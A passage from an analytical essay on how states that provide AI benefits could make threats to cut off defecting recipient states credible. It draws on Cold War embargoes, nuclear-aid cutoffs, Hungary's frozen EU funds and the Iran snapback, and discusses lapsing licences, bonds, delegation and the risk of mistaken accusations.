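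The Soviet Union replaced about 15 million of the 17 million tons by buying from countries such as Argentina and exporting less to its allies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians*. The newspaper argued that the embargo still hurt the Soviet Union, and the substitutes probably cost more. But an AI recipient that could replace the same share of its benefit would lose only about 1.2 of its 10 in a cutoff, far less than the 6 it gains by defecting.

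Farmers still wanted the embargo to end. Ronald Reagan promised during his election campaign to lift it, and did on 24 April 1981, after 16 months. In the statement published by the Reagan Library (1981), he said farmers had been "unfairly singled out" to bear the burden of an ineffective policy. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for almost eight more years.

### Hungary's frozen funds

The EU can withhold money from member states that do not respect the rule of law. In December 2022 it froze about €6.3 billion for Hungary, then governed by Viktor Orbán, because of corruption. The measures suspended 55 per cent of the commitments under three programmes and barred new commitments to universities run by public interest trusts (The Brussels Times, *EU considers restoring €4.2b funding as Hungary claims rule of law progress*, 2026). The European Commission separately suspended other funds until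 Hungary met conditions that included independent courts.

Withholding this money had a political downside for the EU but no financial cost. Many of the EU's foreign-policy decisions need every member's consent, and Orbán could refuse his.

On 13 December 2023 the Commission declared that Hungary had met the conditions on its courts, which made it eligible for about €10.2 billion. Euronews (2026) reports that EU leaders were about to discuss aid and membership talks for Ukraine, and that members of the European Parliament suspected the Commission was paying Orbán to drop his veto. The next day Orbán left the room while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks, but he held up the aid until February.

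The Parliament sued the Commission. In February 2026 Tamara Ćapeta, an advocate general who advises the EU's highest court, recommended annulling the release, though her opinion does not bind the judges. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-225/24* (2026), she found that the Commission had allowed payment before the required reforms were in force or in use, and had not explained why it was departing from its own conditions. She also found that the Parliament had not given enough support for its claim that the Commission misused its powers, so the suspected bargain remains unproven.

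Péter Magyar replaced Orbán as prime minister in May 2026. His government amended more than 100 laws, gave Hungary's anti-corruption authority more power and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The Council of the EU released €4.2 billion on 13 October, according to Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026), less than five weeks after Hungary formally reported its reforms. In November the Commission found that Hungary had also met all but one of the conditions for a separate €10 billion payment. Euronews' *Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn cash on rule of law* (2026) reports that sources expected the penalty for the unmet condition to be "minimal".

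The main freeze therefore lasted almost four years and ended only after a change of government. Nobody knows how much the frozen money contributed to Orbán's defeat. But the EU's quick release of the money afterwards should make its promise to resume payments more believable to the next government it punishes.

### Do governments wait until a cutoff is cheap?

The cases suggest that a provider carries out its threat once it no longer needs the recipient.

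| Decision | What a cutoff would cost the provider | What the provider did | What the recipient did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 1980s | A vital partner in the Afghan war | Kept paying | Continued its weapons programme |
| Pakistan, 1990 | Much less, after the Soviet withdrawal | Stopped aid and aircraft | Kept the programme and tested weapons in 1998 |
| India, 1980 | Good relations during two regional crises | Approved the fuel after a 21-month delay | Accepted no wider inspections |
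| North Korea, 2002 | Almost nothing for Washington, more for Seoul | Stopped the oil within weeks | Restarted its reactor and left the treaty |
| Soviet Union, 1980 | Grain sales and $2.2 billion in support | Imposed an embargo for 16 months | Bought grain elsewhere and stayed in Afghanistan |
| Hungary, 2022 | No money, but friction with a member that had a veto | Froze €6.3 billion | Passed some judicial reforms |
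| Hungary, 2023 | Possibly, agreement on Ukraine | Made €10.2 billion available | Let membership talks open and delayed the aid |

Pakistan is the best test because the recipient stayed the same while its value to Washington changed. The United States cut off aid in 1979, restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, cut it off again after the Soviet withdrawal and restored it after September 2001. Wars and attacks unrelated to Pakistan's enrichment plant changed how much the United States would lose from a cutoff, so that loss does not have to be inferred from what Washington did. Inferring it that way would make the argument circular, which is a risk in the other cases.

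Even so, the evidence from Pakistan has two weaknesses. Pakistan's nuclear programme was further advanced in 1990 than in 1985, so Bush had a stronger legal reason to stop the aid as well as less to lose by stopping it. The cutoff also did not immediately follow the departure of the last Soviet troops in February 1989. The administration certified Pakistan once more that year, even though some officials knew that it had probably crossed limits set by earlier administrations.

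The grain embargo contradicts the pattern more directly, since Carter imposed it while the cost was high. After a shock as large as an invasion, a government can evidently accept a loss that it would avoid after a secret purchase of steel. The cost then helped determine how long the embargo lasted. Similarly, the provider in the AI example will try a one-period cutoff on a 4 per cent chance of success but will not start one that has to last 13 periods.

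North Korea fits the pattern, but cost may not have been decisive there. Hard-liners in the Bush administration had other reasons to welcome an end to the oil shipments, so they might have stopped them even if that had cost more.

### What large collections of threats show

Five well-known cases can't show how often governments carry out such threats. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases in which states threatened or imposed sanctions, including cuts in aid. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases (60 per cent) and only threatened them in the other 567. The United States was the main sender in 48 per cent of all cases, and almost half of all cases were purely trade disputes.

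The 60 per cent is not the share of threats that senders carried out, because some senders imposed sanctions without threatening them first. The 567 cases without sanctions include both cases where the target gave in and cases where the sender backed down. Some threats lapsed, and Morgan and colleagues count a threat as over if they find no mention of it for a year.

Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, used these data to test whether the sender's own cost matters in the way game theory predicts. In the model they tested, a weak target would give in once sanctions began and a tough one would not, and the sender can't tell which kind it faces. If sanctions would be costly for the sender, more weak targets hold out in the hope that it will back down. Its threats should therefore succeed less often, but any sanctions it does impose should succeed more often, because more of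 the targets holding out are weak.

They tried several measures and statistical methods but found no support for either prediction. They concluded that senders and targets seem to pay very little attention to each other, at least in the way the theory requires. This counts against the reasoning in the AI example, where a recipient estimates what a cutoff would cost the provider and defects if the cost is too high. Some real governments may not make that calculation, or may get it badly wrong.

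The result does not show that cost is irrelevant to whether a sender carries out its threat. In the model, the sender imposes sanctions just often enough to make a weak target indifferent between giving in at once and holding out. If the target gains 6 by getting its way and a brief sanction would cost it 10, that probability is

6/(6 + 10) = 37.5 per cent,

and the sender's own cost does not appear in it. A higher cost to the sender changes how many targets hold out. Comparing how often senders carry out cheap and expensive threats could therefore show no difference even if cost strongly affected who was willing to defy them.

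Morgan and Kobayashi suggest studying sanctions as laws that governments enforce and companies adjust to, rather than as bargaining between governments. The Pressler amendment fits that view. Aid to Pakistan stopped when an official could no longer sign the required certification, and nobody had to decide that year that a cutoff was good bargaining.

Statistically, threats succeed more often when the sanctions would hurt the target badly and when an international institution is involved. But states that belong to many of the same international organisations appear to threaten one another more often and impose sanctions less often. A treaty that brings provider and recipient into one body could therefore make a cutoff less likely, as Orbán's veto illustrates.

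### The threats nobody had to carry out

When a threat works, the government that made it doesn't have to carry it out. In 1976 South Korea dropped a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after US pressure that included threats to the two countries' wider relationship, so the United States never had to show whether it would follow through. When it did have to decide whether to cut off a country's benefits, that country had usually doubted the threat or wanted nuclear weapons more than the benefits.

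Suppose a provider has agreements with 100 recipients. It would certainly cut off 60 of them if they defected. The other 40 are close allies or large customers, and each would have only a 20 per cent chance of being cut off if it defected.

| | Firm threats | Doubtful threats | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Threats the provider would carry out | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Recipients that defect | 3 | 20 | 23 |
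| Cutoffs that happen | 3 | 4 | 7 |

The provider would carry out 68 per cent of its threats, but a historian would find 23 defections and seven cutoffs, and might conclude that it carries out only 30 per cent. The lower figure correctly describes how often a cutoff follows a defection, but it is a poor guide to how many recipients the threats deter.

Large datasets only partly solve this problem. They include threats that succeeded before any sanctions began, but Morgan and colleagues leave out standing threats against countries that are obeying the law. They point out that the United States in a sense permanently threatens every state with sanctions for sponsoring terrorism, and that counting all of those cases would vastly overstate how well threats work. An AI agreement would rely on this kind of standing threat, so most of its successes would never enter such a dataset.

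The public record also has a bias in the opposite direction, because a government that expects to back down can avoid making a threat or decline to find that anyone has broken the rules. The certifications of Pakistan in the 1980s were formally findings of compliance, so a count of broken threats could miss them. Nobody knows how many similar cases there are, so it is unclear whether the record makes governments look weaker or firmer than they are.

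### From uranium and grain to AI

A provider of AI benefits would probably want other things from its recipients, as the United States did from Pakistan and India. A recipient might make essential parts for chips, host military bases or hold a deciding vote in an alliance. Its importance could rise suddenly for reasons unrelated to AI, so a threat that was credible when the agreement began could stop being credible within weeks.

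The wording of the condition would matter as much as it did for the Pressler amendment. If a recipient loses its benefits only when it possesses a frontier model, it can gather the chips, data and engineers and remain eligible until the last training run. A provider that wanted to avoid a quarrel could keep certifying it until then. A ban on large unreported computing clusters would take effect earlier, as the Symington amendment's ban on enrichment did. However, Washington also found a way around that amendment.

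Aid to Pakistan, oil for North Korea and funds for Hungary all cost the provider money, so stopping them saved money, and the losses the provider feared were mainly diplomatic. AI firms would earn money by selling access to their models, so a cutoff would lose them revenue. The nearest precedent is the grain embargo. The government spent billions on compensation but still faced enough opposition that its successor promised to end the embargo. A provider state selling AI to an important ally could face both diplomatic and commercial losses, so the nuclear cases may make a cutoff look easier than it would be.

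The availability of substitutes is harder to compare between these cases and AI. One ton of wheat can replace another, and France could replace the United States as a supplier of reactor fuel. A frontier model may have no equal outside the agreement, and a cutoff would then hurt more than the grain embargo did. But for routine office work or translation, a weaker model might be good enough.

The largest difference between these cases and an AI cutoff is probably speed. A provider can switch off access to a model within hours, but a forbidden AI project may also need less time than a nuclear one. Washington spent 21 months deciding about India's fuel, and Hungary's main freeze lasted almost four years before the EU got the reforms it wanted. If a recipient could train a frontier model in six months, it would finish before a cutoff that slow could stop it.

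## Arrangements that make revocation more credible

A provider that expects to hesitate after a defection can act beforehand to make the cutoff happen unless someone stops it, give the decision to someone who would lose less from a cutoff, or reduce the loss of 3. Each arrangement has a weakness, usually that the government that set it up can undo it.

### Licences that lapse

A lapsing licence to use a model or a chip ends on a fixed date unless the provider renews it, whereas an ordinary licence runs until the provider revokes it. Under a lapsing licence, a provider that is divided or would rather avoid a quarrel therefore cuts off a defector if it does nothing.

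Having licences lapse unless renewed changes the default but not the payoffs. In a single round the provider still earns 3 by renewing a defector's licence and nothing by letting it lapse, so it renews. The threat becomes credible only if renewal carries its own penalty. An official might have to declare publicly that the recipient has kept its promise, and a false declaration might lower the provider's payoff by more than 3 through embarrassment or legal trouble. American aid to Pakistan ended in 1990 when the president declined to sign such a declaration, but presidents had been willing to sign for years before that. A government can also quietly weaken the arrangement by granting long licences or making renewal a formality.

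Short licences let a provider stop supply sooner but make accidental lapses more likely. If one renewal in 1,000 fails through a clerical or technical error, a recipient has a 1.2 per cent chance of a lapse each year with monthly licences and a 5 per cent chance with weekly ones.

A licence enforced by hardware could extend revocation to chips that the provider has already delivered. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a tamper-resistant processor that would sit beside an AI chip and enforce agreed rules on its use. The rules would expire after a set time, and a group of approving states would have to agree on their replacement. In the example, a recipient that keeps a quarter of the benefit in installed chips is deterred only if it expects at least an 80 per cent chance of revocation. If the chips stopped working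 too, a 60 per cent chance would be enough.

The recipient can try to defeat this arrangement too, by tampering with the processors, stockpiling ordinary chips or corrupting the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose testing a random sample of finished chips. If inspectors took apart one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one chip from a compromised batch of 1,000.

### The snapback rule

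Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Putting them back would normally have taken nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from its five permanent members, so Russia or China could have protected Iran. The negotiators avoided this by having the Council vote on whether to continue the relief. The text of Resolution 2231, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), lays down this procedure:

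1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody has done so after 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

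A permanent member can veto the resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted, but it can't use a veto to stop them from returning. The state that gave notice can stop the process by telling the Council that it has resolved the issue. The returning sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts that companies already signed in line with the deal.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice under the snapback rule on 28 August 2025. France told the Council that Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019, so the three had waited about six years. The rule prevented other states from blocking them but did not require them to use it. It was due to expire on 18 October, and that deadline may have prompted them to act as much as anything in the procedure did.

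On 19 September, four members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The proposal was five votes short, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later, China and Russia proposed extending the deal for six months and lost by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions returned on 27 September, and it put the old sanctions list back online.

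### Did the sanctions come back?

Russia's representative told the Council on 26 September, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Opponents of the snapback called the notice "null and void" because the three European states had sided with the United States after it left the deal, had kept some national sanctions on Iran, and had allegedly not exhausted the deal's dispute procedures (Security Council Report, 2025). China, Iran and Russia restated their position in a joint letter (United Nations, *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, 2025).

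They maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on that date and that its expiry removed the Iranian question from the Council's agenda. The European states reply that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired, and that the sanctions committee and its panel of experts exist again. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) still described both positions nine months after the vote.

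The dispute has had practical effects. The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (August 2026) linked a long delay in the Council's work to disagreement over the snapback and who should lead the Iran committee. The Secretary-General proposed experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved them. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel's mandate, though 11 members supported it, according to Gulf News' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). The United States then began seeking a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

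The rule therefore prevented a veto of the decision to restore sanctions, but states could still refuse to enforce them. A coalition that bans chip sales to a defector has the same problem, because a member that calls the ban void can keep selling. An AI provider that switches off its own servers avoids it, because nobody else has to agree that the cutoff is lawful.

### Who can block whom

Shared control by several states can make a cutoff more or less likely, depending on whether all must agree to revoke the benefits or all must agree to renew them. The table compares these two rules, assuming that each state decides independently and has a 30 per cent chance of favouring a cutoff after a defection. The last column assumes that each state also has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to renew for a recipient that has kept its promise.

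| States sharing control | Defector loses supply if all must agree to revoke | Defector loses supply if all must agree to renew | Innocent recipient loses supply if all must agree to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 51% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 66% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 83% | 23% |

The recipient in the example is deterred only if defecting raises its chance of being cut off by at least 60 percentage points. If all states must agree to revoke, the increase never reaches 60 points, however many states take part. It just reaches 60 with five states if all must agree to renew. With nine states under that rule, so many innocent recipients would lose supply that the increase falls below 60 again.

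A defector could undo the renewal rule by winning over every state that might refuse, which is harder than winning over one. But any single state could also hold up an innocent recipient's licence until it got a favour in return. If the states are close allies, they will tend to decide alike, so adding more of them has a smaller effect than the table shows.

### Delegating to a tougher agent

Svensson proposed that aid donors give part of their budget to an international agency that cares less about poverty than they do. A provider that loses 6 per period from a cutoff, half of it because of sympathy, would need a 52 per cent chance of success to start a five-period cutoff. An agent without that sympathy would lose 3 per period and need only a 26 per cent chance. In a single round, the agent would still supply a defector, because it would still lose 3 by cutting it off. It would cut off the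 defector even then only if it also ignored the lost revenue and goodwill and had its own reason to act, such as a legal duty.

The government can undo the delegation by overruling or dismissing the agent. Delegation therefore works only if doing so would be worse for the government than the cutoff, perhaps because the law gives the agent a fixed term or because the agent answers to several states.

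*Samaritan Agents* (Hagen 2003) showed that a donor can do better with an agent that cares more about poverty than the donor does. In the model, the donor divides a fixed budget between two countries. For example, a dollar of aid might raise consumption by a dollar in the first country but by only 50 cents in the second. Both governments decide how much to invest, and the agent then allocates the aid, giving less to a government whose investments have paid off. Each government in effect keeps only a share of what its investments earn, and the two shares add up to one.

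The second country ends up poorer, so an agent that cares more about poverty gives it more. Its government then keeps a larger share of the returns on its investment and invests more, while the first country's government invests less. In the simplest version, the second country's income rises by as much as the first country's falls. The donor still gains overall, because raising income by a dollar takes two dollars of aid in the second country and only one in the first. Hagen proved the result for cases where returns to investment diminish fairly quickly, and a later version appeared in the *Journal of Development Economics* in 2006.

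Hagen's result suggests having separate agencies divide benefits and revoke them, because an agency tough enough to revoke benefits might divide scarce computing power in a way that discourages the poorest recipients from building anything of their own. The result doesn't support putting a more compassionate agency in charge of cutoffs, since Hagen's agent divides a budget and never has to carry out a threat.

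Finding a tougher agent may also be difficult. *Strategic Aid Financing*, from FREE Policy Briefs, points out that donor states set the aims of international agencies, so there is no obvious reason for an agency to care less about poverty than its founders. The brief also describes a different advantage of shared funds, from a 2016 model by Simon and Valasek. Donors with different favourite recipients bargain over a common pool, and a donor has a stronger bargaining position when its favourite has behaved well. Recipients therefore compete for money even if nobody can enforce the conditions. States that pooled their AI computing power could create the same competition, provided that there was not enough for every recipient.

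### Deposits that a defector forfeits

The recipient could place a bond with a third party and lose it if it defects. If the provider receives the bond when it cuts off a defector, the bond offsets the provider's loss and gives the provider a reason to refuse any deal to skip the punishment. With a bond of 4, the provider gets 4 from a cutoff and 3 from continuing to supply, so the threat is credible even in a single round.

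The same bond also tempts the provider to cut off a restrained recipient. Supplying that recipient is worth 11 to the provider, but cutting it off and taking the bond would be worth 8 + 4 = 12. Any bond above 3 both makes revocation credible and creates this temptation. The holder should therefore release the bond only after an independent body has confirmed the defection and the provider has stopped supply.

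A bond could also deter defection on its own if the holder seized it from every proven defector, whatever the provider did. But a recipient that expected supply to continue would gain 6 a period by defecting, worth 60 today, so the bond would have to exceed 60, or six periods of the entire benefit. Most governments could not deposit that much. The provider could help by paying part of each year's benefit into the account, to be released later.

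A provider and recipient can undo an ordinary escrow contract by jointly asking for the money back. They might well agree to do that after a defection, so the contract should also require the consent of someone who would lose from the refund, such as the other recipients.

### Penalties for a lenient provider

In a 2014 article, Candel-Sánchez proposed penalising the donor instead. The donor owes a penalty on each unit of aid it pays, at a rate that falls to zero when the recipient government completes the reform. Only the government knows how much the reform will cost it, so the government first announces its costs and the donor announces a number that helps set the penalty rate. The donor does best to choose a number high enough that the government will reform fully whatever its true costs, and the government then gains nothing by lying about them. The government completes the reform, and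 the donor pays the aid without penalty.

The AI provider would need to face a penalty of more than 3 for each period in which it supplied a known defector, or more than 6 if it sympathised with the recipient's public. If the penalty is credible and the threat deters defection, the provider never incurs the penalty.

The penalty would be hard to collect. The provider may be the most powerful member of the agreement, and unless it had deposited the money in advance, it could refuse to pay or could leave the agreement. The penalty also gives the provider a new reason not to find that a defection has happened. If the provider controls that finding, it can avoid the fine, much as American presidents used waivers and certifications to avoid cutting off aid to Pakistan. An independent inspectorate is therefore more important for this arrangement than for most of the others.

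### Compensating the firms

A state can compensate its firms for lost sales. Suppose the whole loss of 3 is one firm's lost profit. If the state pays the firm 2, the firm's own loss falls to 1, so it has less reason to lobby against the cutoff or evade it. But the state is 2 worse off, and the state and the firm together still lose 3. Whether this makes the threat more credible depends on how much the state already cared about the firm's loss.

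| Weight the state gives to the firm's loss | Cost of a cutoff to the state without compensation | Cost with compensation of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| The same as its own losses | 3 | 3 |
| Twice its own losses | 6 | 4 |

Compensating firms makes a state's threat more credible if those firms influence its decisions. If the state can order them to stop, a duty to compensate makes the threat less credible, because the state must pay for each cutoff. In either case, compensation may not end opposition to a cutoff. American farmers still wanted the grain embargo to end despite $2.2 billion in support.

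The state could raise the money beforehand through a levy on the firms' foreign AI sales. If the law reserved the money for compensation, the treasury would give up nothing by paying it out, and only the firm's remaining loss of 1 would count against a cutoff. A legislature could undo this by diverting the money. Full compensation would remove the firm's remaining loss too, but a fully insured firm has no reason to avoid customers that are likely to defect, and every firm has an incentive to overstate its losses.

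Scher and colleagues suggest compensating a different group, the owners of AI chips. Governments could buy the chips, or subsidise electricity for owners who move them into monitored buildings. That would help inspectors find a defection, but it wouldn't compensate a model developer for a lost customer.

### Smaller cutoffs and cheaper benefits

A provider that is unwilling to cut off a benefit entirely may be willing to start with a small cut. It could then withdraw more of the benefit the longer the defection lasts.

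| Period of the defection | Share of the benefit withdrawn | Provider's loss | Recipient's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0.6 | 14 |
| Second | 60% | 1.8 | 10 |
| Third and later | 100% | 3 | 6 |

Restraint is worth 10 a period to the recipient. Relative to that, a recipient that plans to defect permanently gains 4 in the first period, breaks even in the second and loses 4 in every later one. This schedule deters it because the net loss is 28.4 in present value. But a recipient that needs only two periods to train its model comes out 4 ahead and can then return to restraint. Gradual steps therefore work much better against slow or repeated violations, such as lax reporting of chips, than against a quick training run.

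A graduated scheme fails if the provider never takes the next step. A published timetable makes a missed step easier to notice, and each step taken on time gives the recipient some reason to expect the next.

The provider can also make revocation more credible by choosing a benefit it can withdraw at little loss. In the version of the example where the provider's 3 consists of 2 in profit and 1 in goodwill, it could sell at cost and pass the 2 on to the recipient as a lower price. The provider would then lose only 1 from a cutoff, and the benefit would be worth 12 to the recipient. A 50 per cent chance of revocation would be enough to deter the recipient, down from 60 per cent. With only 1 to lose, the provider could also outlast a recipient that has stockpiled chips.

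A firm has no commercial reason to supply a recipient for almost no profit, so the state would have to require this or pay for it, and the firm would push to raise its prices again. The firm would also have less reason to continue supplying a recipient that keeps its word, because it earns so little from doing so.

### What happens to a state that leaves

A recipient might openly withdraw instead of cheating. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses the standard treaty language that lets a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. It requires 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

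During that year the state must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous systems after it leaves. It must surrender or disable its chipmaking equipment as well as its large chip clusters. After it leaves, other states may still use sabotage, seizure or military force against it if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write that every party regards a departing state as having given up its right to AI infrastructure. The withdrawal article does not specify whether the state keeps other benefits, such as access to models, during the year of notice.

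These terms make leaving expensive for the recipient without making a cutoff any cheaper for the provider. Scher and colleagues describe three additions that would rely less on the cooperation of the departing government, though they kept the draft to what they call minimal deterrence:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in the chip clusters that would let each country permanently shut off the other's.
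- New chips could need continuing approval from several states, which would stop approving a departed member's chips.
- States could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, where the host could confiscate or destroy it.

The switches are the most drastic arrangement and may be the least credible, because a country that used its switch would expect the other to retaliate and disable its chips too. Under the approval scheme, the remaining members can withdraw benefits by letting approval lapse, which has the same advantages and risks as any licence that expires unless renewed. Moving the infrastructure abroad gives the decision to the host, which might be as reluctant as the provider to offend a departing state.

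### Mistaken accusations

The main objection to automatic revocation is that it punishes whoever the monitors accuse, rightly or wrongly. Suppose 5 out of 100 recipient states defect, and the monitors catch 90 per cent of defectors but also accuse 10 per cent of the innocent. On average, they would accuse 4.5 defectors and 9.5 innocent states, so about two-thirds of the cutoffs would punish states that had kept their promises.

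A recipient that fears this has less to gain from restraint and may build its own models as insurance. Iran, for example, began to exceed the nuclear deal's limits in 2019, the year after the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions. China told the Security Council that American pressure had deprived Iran of the deal's economic gains and left it "no choice", while France blamed Iran's own decisions. Resolution 2231 contained an automatic penalty for a breach by Iran but none for a provider that left the deal.

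Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc of states designed the hardware licensing mechanism, it might build in hidden flaws that let it restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. They consider joint design and detailed international review as safeguards.

One reply to the objection is to have a second team check each accusation before the cutoff. Suppose this team has the same error rates as the first, and its errors are independent. Together, the teams would catch 81 per cent of defectors and wrongly condemn 1 per cent of the innocent. Defecting still raises the chance of a cutoff by 80 percentage points, as it did with one team, but now only about a fifth of the cutoffs are mistaken. If both teams rely on the same satellite photographs or the same informer, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the improvement will be smaller.

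A review delays the cutoff. A recipient certain of a permanent cutoff is still deterred if supply continues for up to four periods after the defection begins, but a training run that needs only three could finish before supply ends. Scher and colleagues keep their timetable short for this reason. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. A disputed case could still take much longer, because the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision.

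A review also gives the accused time to bargain. During the 30-day snapback period, the European states offered to extend the deal if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed negotiations. Iran signed an agreement with the inspectors on 9 September, and Russia and China cited it as a reason to wait. The Europeans went ahead, but another government might have accepted the partial concession. The power to withdraw a notice protects a state accused by mistake, but it also restores the discretion that an automatic rule is supposed to remove.

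The provider could instead withdraw part of the benefit when a recipient is accused and the rest if the accusation is confirmed. If it withheld 30 per cent during the review, an innocent recipient would lose 3 a period rather than 10. A guilty recipient would get 7 from the remaining benefit and 6 from its project, or 13 in all, so it would profit for as long as the review lasted.

Aarne and Petrie discuss a softer default for hardware. If the approving states could not agree on new rules, they could extend the old ones for a time, or the chips could fall back on a basic set of permitted uses. This protects a recipient from a single hostile state. But if the permitted uses preserved more than 4 of the 10 the benefit is worth, the recipient could lose less than the 6 it gains by defecting, and even a guaranteed lapse would not deter it.

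Finally, the provider could promise to compensate any recipient that it cuts off by mistake. If a fifth of cutoffs are mistaken and each mistake costs the recipient 10, full compensation raises the provider's average cost per cutoff from 3 to 5. A one-period cutoff then needs a 7 per cent chance of success instead of 4 per cent. For a provider in a long relationship, this reduces credibility only slightly, and the promise gives the provider a reason to check its evidence before it acts.
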